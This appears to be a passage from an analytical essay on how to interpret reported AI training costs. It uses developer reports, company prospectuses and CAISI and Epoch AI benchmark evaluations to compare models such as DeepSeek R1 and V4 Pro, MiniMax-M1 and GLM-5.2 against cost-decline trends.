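R1 therefore cost about $5.9 million, and the newly disclosed $294,000 is 5% of that. Altman's $100 million is at least 17 times R1's total, without adjusting for the time that had passed since 2023. Using $294,000 in the trend calculation would understate R1's cost by a factor of 20. At g = 4, costs take more than two years to fall that much.

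Press accounts also matched the total cost to only part of the training. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reported that the model was trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. That is about 41,000 GPU-hours, which cost $82,000 at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour. Most of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, which took 198 hours on the same number of chips.

R1's reported cost is broader than V3's in one way, because it includes R1-Zero, which was arguably research for R1, while V3's excludes earlier research. R1's cost still excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

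The check that works for pretraining is much weaker here. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million in total. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six more. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess for illustration, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is only about 4% of what the chips could do in 101,000 GPU-hours at their 16-bit peak.

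With a result this low, a report of 50,000 GPU-hours, or of 200,000, would have passed the test just as easily. The low result doesn't mean that DeepSeek wasted its chips. As Zhao and colleagues explain, when a model generates one token at a time, its speed is soon limited by how fast the chip can read data from memory, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, outsiders will find it harder to check their cost reports with this kind of arithmetic.

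### Figures for Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax-M1

In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. CNBC reported that it cost $4.6 million to train. Willison quoted the report and noted that the figure came from an unnamed source. Moonshot did not comment on the figure for The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025), but its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, soon answered a question about it on Reddit. *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) quotes him as saying that it "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments are a major part of it.

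Yang neither confirmed the figure nor gave another. His explanation is reasonable for the total cost of developing a model, since one experiment may benefit several models. It is less convincing for the final training run, because a developer can count the GPU-hours that run used.

Nobody has said which training stages the $4.6 million figure for K2 Thinking covers. The model is a variant of an earlier one, Kimi K2, so the sum could refer to the added training, to the base model or to both. It is almost 16 times what DeepSeek spent on turning V3's base model into R1, and 83% of the cost of V3. That looks more like the cost of a pretraining run than of a modest reasoning stage, but Moonshot may have spent far more on reasoning than DeepSeek did. Without GPU-hours or a list of stages, the figure shouldn't go into a trend calculation.

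MiniMax, another Chinese developer, gave an official figure. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for the M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. Three weeks on that many chips is about 258,000 GPU-hours, which implies a price of $2.07 an hour, so the figures are consistent. The paper also clearly labels the cost as that of reinforcement learning.

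A reader who takes the $534,700 for the cost of the whole model will still badly misjudge M1 against the trend. MiniMax reported that M1 was comparable or superior to the original R1, released five months earlier. With R1 as the reference model and s at 1, the expected cost ratio at g = 4 is 1.8. Dividing R1's $5.86 million by $534,700 gives an actual ratio of 11, so M1 would seem to have beaten the trend by a factor of six.

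But MiniMax built M1 from an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, which uses 45.9 billion parameters per token. It first continued that model's pretraining on another 7.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 60% of V3's entire pretraining compute. At V3's cost per operation, it would have cost about $3.3 million, six times as much as the reinforcement learning. This estimate is rough because M1's design differs from V3's.

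Adding the two stages gives $3.9 million and lowers the actual ratio to 1.5, slightly below the expected 1.8, so the model no longer looks like a breakthrough. Counting the original pretraining of MiniMax-Text-01 would lower the ratio further. The reinforcement learning wasn't unusually cheap either. It cost 1.8 times as much as everything DeepSeek counted in its $294,000 figure, though MiniMax could not have known this because DeepSeek had not yet published it.

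### A checklist for a reported cost

1. Which stages does the figure cover? If pretraining, context extension or post-training is missing and the developer has published the parameters and tokens, estimate the FLOP and add the cost. Leave experiments out of both models' costs or include them in both.

2. Which chip price did the developer use? Divide the dollars by the GPU-hours. For an H800 in 2025, about $2 pointed to rental, and a much lower result would suggest ownership cost. If there are no GPU-hours and no stated price, allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction.

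3. Which base model did the developer start from? Add the cost of training it, once, even if another company paid for it. The smaller figure is what the newcomer spent, but the capability of the finished model depends on both.

4. Whose data went into the training? Find out whether a stronger model wrote some of the examples. If it did, part of the saving may come from distillation, and the cost of training the stronger model will be in someone else's accounts or in an earlier line of the developer's own.

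5. Did someone measure the figure or infer it? Logged GPU-hours are the best evidence, followed by a measured speed multiplied by the number of tokens. An outsider's estimate is weaker, and an unnamed source's total with no list of stages is weaker still. For pretraining, calculate the speed per chip. A result above the chip's peak means that at least one of the published numbers is wrong, while V3 and Llama 3.1 405B both came out at about a third of the 16-bit peak.

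## What company accounts add

MiniMax put the cost of M1's reinforcement learning at $534,700. In the twelve months to September 2025, the company spent about $141 million on R&D compute, more than 260 times as much. The larger figure is public because MiniMax had to publish a prospectus with detailed accounts to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A model report usually covers one model, and sometimes only one stage of its training, whereas company accounts cover the whole budget but seldom break it down by model.

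### The share that goes to final runs

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also called Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong the same month. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the two prospectuses to estimate how much of each company's R&D compute spending went to final training runs, and compares the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

The two Chinese companies rent most of their computing, so the compute expense in their accounts is close to the rent for what they used in that period. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, and Z.ai's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud providers. Z.ai also owns some equipment, which its R&D compute figure leaves out, so its true total is somewhat higher.

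OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research computing, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If it was three years, the total would be $6 billion.

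Companies pay for training some months before they release a model. Denain and Wu therefore matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

The prospectuses don't include the cost of the final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated each model's training compute and used it to work out the GPU-hours and rental cost. They assumed the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For a model trained in 8-bit arithmetic, they raised the peak to 1.513 × 10^15. They then drew values from these ranges 50,000 times to see how much the results varied.

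DeepSeek-V3 offers a test of these assumptions. For V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the 8-bit peak and the middle of each range give 2.6 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million, close to the 2.664 million hours and $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported for pretraining. The agreement is partly luck, since using either end of the utilization range would change the hours by about half, but the assumptions are reasonable for a Chinese developer using these chips.

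The table shows the results. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share going to final runs | Final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, such as between runs or after a failed job.

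### How firm the percentages are

The price and utilization ranges alone leave each Chinese estimate uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, so Z.ai's share could be roughly 6% to 25%. The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same amount of reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range.

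Most of OpenAI's final-run spending went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, though it's unlikely that every guess is wrong in the same direction.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company didn't disclose. Denain and Wu's median estimate is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider the median reasonable because it makes Hailuo about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, and Hailuo products brought in 32.7% of revenue. If Hailuo cost $51 million and everything else stayed the same, final runs would be nearly half of MiniMax's R&D compute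 spending.

Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. But this calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs and still counts its experiments in the total, so 12.2% is too low for the rest of the company. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute equaled its share of revenue, the corrected figure would be about 18%.

MiniMax's total is also in doubt. Denain and Wu put its spending on R&D compute at $141 million for all of 2025, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the first nine months alone. Both figures can't be right unless they count different things. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax kept spending at the same rate in the last quarter, it spent about $190 million over the year, and the share going to final runs drops to 17%.

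The finding that final runs took less than half of the money still holds despite all this. The exact percentages are much less certain, and the differences between the companies could easily come from errors in the estimates.

### Comparing like with like

Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on R&D compute, including $12 million on a final run, and end up with equally good models. The first publishes the cost of its final run, while a newspaper reports the second's entire R&D compute budget as the cost of its model. The first developer then seems about eight times as efficient, although both spent the same amount.

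Mixing up the two kinds of cost creates a false gap equal to 1 divided by the share that goes to final runs. The gap is a factor of 4.4 at MiniMax's share, 8.1 at Z.ai's and 10.4 at OpenAI's. If training costs fall fourfold a year, ordinary progress takes 13 to 20 months to produce a real difference of that size. Amodei's whole estimate for V3, including its weaker performance, was a factor of 8. So a reader who makes this mistake can take an ordinary model for a breakthrough.

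The rule is to compare a final run with a final run, or an R&D budget with an R&D budget. OpenAI's $5 billion R&D budget is about 900 times the $5.576 million reported for V3's final run, but GPT-4.5's final run cost about 70 times as much as V3's. That 70-fold gap is a real difference in training spending, which the trend calculation then has to account for using the models' age and capability.

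Comparing the cost of a final training run with a company's total expenses, rather than with its R&D compute spending, increases the mismatch by another factor of about two. R&D compute was 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Much of the rest went to staff and to serving customers.

When only an R&D budget is available, multiplying it by 10% to 23% gives a rough estimate of what the final training runs cost. For Anthropic, which reportedly spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, the estimate is $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion. This isn't suitable as a reference cost, because it covers all the models Anthropic released over about a year and the percentages come from other companies. It is still enough to conclude that a claimed cost of $4 billion for one model is probably a budget.

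The share can also change from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for developing GPT-5 as a whole. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Comparing only the final runs would make GPT-5 look like the cheaper model to create. Such a comparison measures how efficiently a company trained the released model, but it can miss a large increase in the research behind it.

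### DeepSeek's hardware

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, financed DeepSeek itself, so there was no prospectus in January 2025. Patel and colleagues instead estimated from outside the company that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

They were confident only of the first $500 million. The larger estimate reflects their belief that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips, including about 10,000 H800s and another 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably H20s, a version that Nvidia could still sell in China. DeepSeek had many H20s on order, so the estimate may include chips that were not yet running. DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading.

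The $1.6 billion is a purchase price, so it doesn't measure the cost of one training run. DeepSeek's H800s and H100s alone could supply about 175 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's reported training took 2.788 million, or 1.6%. That is far below the shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek may have run unusually many experiments, but it also used the same chips to train other models and answer customers' requests, and it may not have had all of them for a full year.

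If final runs did take 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, V3's $5.576 million would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. This estimate uses percentages from other companies and could be far off, but it is still a more sensible guess at the computing cost of developing V3 than the price of every server DeepSeek could use.

### The Anthropic and SpaceX filings

The compute figures reported from the listing documents Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 are for the whole company, so they don't show what a leading American developer pays to train a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter but no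 cost for any single model. These sums include the computing that serves customers, so they aren't R&D budgets either.

Dollar totals also don't reliably show how much computing Anthropic used. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about half of that was for short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Higher prices therefore account for part of the increase from the second quarter. Outsiders can't easily correct for this. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the filing doesn't disclose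 how much Anthropic pays each of its main cloud suppliers.

SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, also filed to go public in 2026. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's filing disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. That contract is for renting computing capacity, and it doesn't show what Anthropic spent on a particular Claude model or what SpaceX spent on a version of Grok. So "a few $10M's" is still the best available figure for Sonnet, the reference model in Amodei's estimate.

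### Whether followers can skip the experiments

A company behind the frontier can spend less on research because others have already paid to find out which methods work. It can learn from their papers, rumors, researchers it hires or studying their models. Even knowing that something is possible saves it money on dead ends. On this view, such a company can fairly leave the leaders' experiments out of its costs.

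Whether that is fair depends on what the cost figure is used for. An investor estimating how much money a new competitor needs should count only that company's own experiments. But the trend calculation already excludes both companies' experiments, so a follower gets no further allowance for having run fewer. Methods learned from others may also make the follower's final training run cheaper. That saving is part of the ordinary fall in costs, because its competitors could use the same methods.

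Followers can sometimes catch up quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, and before its full design was public, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half as much training compute. This is good evidence that ideas spread, but it doesn't show how many experiments the academics needed.

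If followers need fewer experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai hardly does, since its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's result also depends on the guess about Hailuo. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given only three companies and errors this large.

The share may be a poor test in any case. A follower that saves on experiments could spend the money testing its own ideas, which would keep its share low even if it had learned a great deal from others. Its share could also be high for reasons unrelated to experiments. For example, generating synthetic data counts as R&D compute, and a company needs to generate less data if it collects training examples from another company's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

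The accounts contradict the stronger claim that followers can skip the experiments altogether. For every dollar spent on final training, MiniMax spent over three dollars on other R&D compute, and Z.ai spent seven. A newcomer that budgets only for the published cost of another company's final run will probably run out of money before it has a comparable model.

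## What benchmark scores show about the capability gap

Amodei's factor of 2 for the gap between V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a guess. To replace it with an estimate, we have to measure how far apart the two models are and then work out how much training compute would close the gap.

Developers and outside testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming jobs. They usually report the percentage of tasks a model solves. These percentages are hard to compare, because going from 50% to 55% may be a small improvement, while going from 94% to 99% means the model has stopped making most of its mistakes. A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, often within a year or two, so an old reference model and a new model may have few tests in common.

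### Combining many tests into one scale

Item response theory, a method from exam scoring, deals with both problems. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Every model i has an ability θ, every task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The model's odds, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is its ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Raising a model's ability by 1.1 therefore triples its odds on every task.

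Suppose model A solves 50% of an easy test and model B solves 75%, and all the tasks on it are equally hard. A's odds are 1 and B's are 3, so B's ability is 1.1 higher. On a harder test, B solves 25% and a newer model C solves 50%. B's odds are now 1/3 and C's are 1, so C's ability is another 1.1 above B's. Although A and C have never taken the same test, we can infer that C is 2.2 above A, and predict that C would solve 90% of the easy test and A 10% of the hard one. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all of them.

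The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They used each benchmark's average score because results for single tasks are often unavailable. Some benchmarks mix very easy and very hard tasks, so their averages rise slowly as models improve. The formula therefore has an extra number α for each benchmark, which sets how steeply its score rises:

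score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated both from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the estimated capabilities explained about 81% of the variation on average, which is good for a method that describes each model with one number.

Epoch AI rescales the results so that the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a 10-point gap is meant to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

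### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, and a week later CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of it on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI ran the models at their highest reasoning settings.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
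|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
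| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but all four models scored so close to the maximum that the tests barely distinguish them. It scored far below GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard hacking challenges, and on PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in another programming language.

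CAISI combined the benchmark scores using item response theory, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. It should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and 61% of those that V4 Pro has a one-in-ten chance of solving.

The gap looks smaller in the raw percentages. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, scores of 32% and 71% are only a fivefold difference in odds. This is partly because every benchmark has some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can, which brings their average scores closer together.

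CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so its capability lag is eight months. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

DeepSeek describes V4 more modestly than these scores suggest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek compares V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in its technical paper, and says that V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months.

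### Public tests and held-out tests

Once a benchmark's tasks are public, they can end up in training data, and developers can train models on similar ones. Developers can also decide which scores to publish after seeing them. CAISI tried to avoid both problems by committing to its list of nine benchmarks before it knew the results and including two held-out tests, whose tasks aren't public: PortBench, which CAISI built itself, and a semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2.

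V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by more on the held-out tests. It was 5 percentage points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, but 16 behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro with the public tests in mind. It isn't proof, because fixing a fault and rewriting a whole tool are different skills, and V4 Pro may just be worse at rewriting.

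But outsiders can't see the held-out tests, so they don't know whether some tasks are faulty or whether the software happens to suit American models better. Such details can matter a good deal. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, the model scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that its developer had recommended. The held-out tests also strongly influence V4 Pro's combined score. CAISI gives the five domains equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine tests in its domain, so it may account for as much as a fifth of the result.

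CAISI may also not be a neutral tester, because it belongs to a government that regards China as a rival in AI. An earlier NIST announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, warned that DeepSeek's models might endanger US national security. Readers who distrust CAISI can't rerun PortBench to see if they get the same result.

These are good reasons to want more openness, but they don't account for the eight-month gap. V4 Pro was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, though CAISI estimated that score from only some of the tasks. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

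The best support comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a larger and different set of tests. V4 Pro scores 149.7 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, which gives the same lag of about eight months. Opus 4.6 is well ahead at 155.6. V4 Pro's uncertainty range is wide (146.9 to 156.9), so the index alone can't rule out DeepSeek's more favorable comparison. But two separate evaluations give a lag of about eight months, and the two-month figure comes from tests that DeepSeek selected.

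### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. PortBench is secret, but that matters less here because GLM-5.2 was also well behind on the public SWE-Bench Verified, at 75% against 87%. It scored below the older Opus 4.6 on both tests.

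Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The overall result again agrees with Epoch AI's index, where GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.8. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 by then, so PortBench was the only held-out test among the nine. So a lag of several months appears even when nearly all the tests are public.

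The official evidence on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 covers only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's assessment of it two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between reports mean little. K3's combined cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. It is also a poor measure of K3's general capability.

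### From a score gap to a compute factor

To turn a score gap into s, the capability factor, we need to know how scores rise with compute. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The number b stands for the quality of the training methods, and k sets how much capability a developer gains from extra compute. Two models on the same scaling curve have the same b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes it and leaves gap = k × ln(s), so

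s = e^(gap ÷ k)

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each. The estimates were 0.18 for the first Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. The researchers were suspicious of the 0.12 but had no good reason to leave it out.

They also fitted a single line through all models with known compute, which gave 0.22. That is probably too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the figure includes some of the gains from methods.

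On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their 20-point gap on Epoch AI's index therefore equals 0.84 original units, and a k of 0.168 becomes 4 index points. So s is e raised to a quarter of the gap in index points. It is 2 for a gap of 2.8 points and 10 for a gap of 9.2 points.

If Amodei's guess is right, V3 should score 2.8 points below Sonnet. Its actual score in Epoch AI's table is 133.0. The next table compares that score with those of GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A negative gap means V3 scored higher.

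| Reference model | Index score | Gap to V3 | s if k = 0.12 | s if k = 0.168 | s if k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | −4.3 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | −3.0 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

For the June version of Sonnet, s is about 0.5, whereas Amodei guessed 2. Reaching V3's capability with Sonnet's methods would have taken roughly twice Sonnet's compute. If the index is right, V3 was therefore ahead of Sonnet, and Amodei was wrong to place it behind. The difference from his guess is even larger for GPT-4o.

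He may have meant the October version, which Anthropic was selling when he wrote. That version is slightly ahead of V3, and its s of 1.4 is too close to 2 for the scores to distinguish the two values. But the training dates he gave, roughly January to April 2024, fit the June version. The cost, date and capability in a trend calculation should all belong to the same model. Anthropic presumably trained the October version further, which would make it more expensive than the June version and closer in age to V3.

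The choice changes whether V3 counts as on trend. If costs fall fourfold a year and s is 0.47, the June Sonnet should have cost only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as V3. If Sonnet cost $20 million to $40 million, it actually cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much, so V3 would have beaten the trend by a factor of at least 2.4.

The result depends on small differences between uncertain scores. V3's range on the index runs from 129.4 to 139.0, which allows any s between 0.1 and 1.2 even with the June Sonnet fixed at 130. Sonnet's score is uncertain too, and its range extends up to 137.5, so Amodei's value of 2 remains possible, although it isn't the best fit to the benchmark scores.

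The value of k may also be wrong for these models. It comes from Meta's models, and other developers may gain more from extra compute. Ho and colleagues assume that k is the same at every scale and has not changed over time, but they didn't have enough data to test this. An error in k has little effect on s when two models are one point apart but a large effect when they are ten points apart, where s is 8 if k is 0.20 and 33 if k is 0.12.

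### From a lag to a compute factor

We can't put CAISI's scores directly into this formula, because the k of 0.168 is for Ho and colleagues' scale and nobody has published one for CAISI's. A gap of 460 points on CAISI's scale is 2.65 in units of θ, and dividing that by 0.168 would give an s of about seven million. But CAISI also reports a lag in months, which we can convert.

For this we need the growth of effective compute, which is the compute that a model's capability would require if methods had stayed the same. It grows when developers use more compute and also when they find better methods. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, this is the same as multiplying effective compute by e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168), or about 26, every year. A lag then gives

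s = 26^(lag in years)

For V4 Pro's eight-month gap, s is about 9 when comparing it with the best models at the time of its release. When comparing it with GPT-5, which it roughly equals, s is 1.

The index scores offer a check. GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, which is 8.9 points more than V4 Pro, and the first formula also gives an s of about 9. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the same k and much of the same benchmark data. The eight-month lag gives an s of 21 if k is 0.12 and 6 if k is 0.20.

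One can also estimate the growth of effective compute without using k. The training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and an eight-month lag gives an s of 6. This estimate has a weakness too, because the threefold figure is very uncertain.

The expected cost depends heavily on the dispute over held-out tests. With 26-fold growth, s is 1.7 for DeepSeek's two-month comparison, 2.3 to 5.1 for the three to six months in DeepSeek's own description, and 9 for CAISI's eight months. A reader who accepts the two-month comparison will therefore expect V4 Pro to have cost about five times what a reader who accepts CAISI's lag would expect, and will be much more impressed by a low figure.

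### What one number hides

Two models with similar overall scores can be good at different things. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives an example from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. If we take Astra as the reference and assume the same k for both scales, s is 1.6 for overall capability and 0.5 for software engineering.

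Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image use. Someone who mainly cares about programming could therefore reasonably put Sonnet further ahead of V3 than the index does, which may help to explain Amodei's view of V3. The s in a trend calculation should match the claim being tested. If a company says it has built a cheap programming model, software engineering scores are a better guide than the overall index.

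Training aimed at benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may do this more than other developers, so the index could understate the gap between these models and closed ones. The warning applies to V3, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which all have open weights.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in models generally. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, since random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large.

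A difference of 0.12 equals only two or three months of frontier progress, but at a k of 0.168 it doubles or halves s. If DeepSeek had gained that much from targeting benchmarks and Anthropic had gained nothing, the s of 0.47 for V3 against the June Sonnet would rise to about 1. Benchmark training too slight for this test to detect could therefore remove half of V3's apparent lead over the trend.

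Developers can also raise scores by having a model reason longer before it answers, which adds to the cost of each use. R1 does this, and its users pay for the extra computing. It scores 139.7 on the index, 6.7 points more than V3, but took at most about a fifth more training compute. DeepSeek would have needed about five times the compute to gain that much by moving along V3's scaling curve.

Comparing a reasoning model with an older model that answers immediately will therefore make the reasoning model's training look too efficient. With GPT-4o as the reference, R1's s is 0.07, as if reaching R1's capability took 15 times GPT-4o's training compute. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the reference, R1 is 3.0 points behind and s is 2.1. The earlier comparison treated R1 and o1 as equally capable and gave an expected ratio of at least 2.2. Including the gap between them raises that ratio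 to about 4.7, which explains much more of the estimated tenfold difference in their training compute.

Even two reasoning models may use very different amounts of computing on each answer. When Ho and colleagues had several scores for a model at different settings, they used the highest, so their scale doesn't show how much computing the model needed to reach that score. CAISI limits how many tokens models can use on some tests. On PortBench, the limit is a million per task, after weighting different kinds of tokens. A limit makes the comparison fairer, but a model that works slowly and thoroughly may do better with a higher limit.

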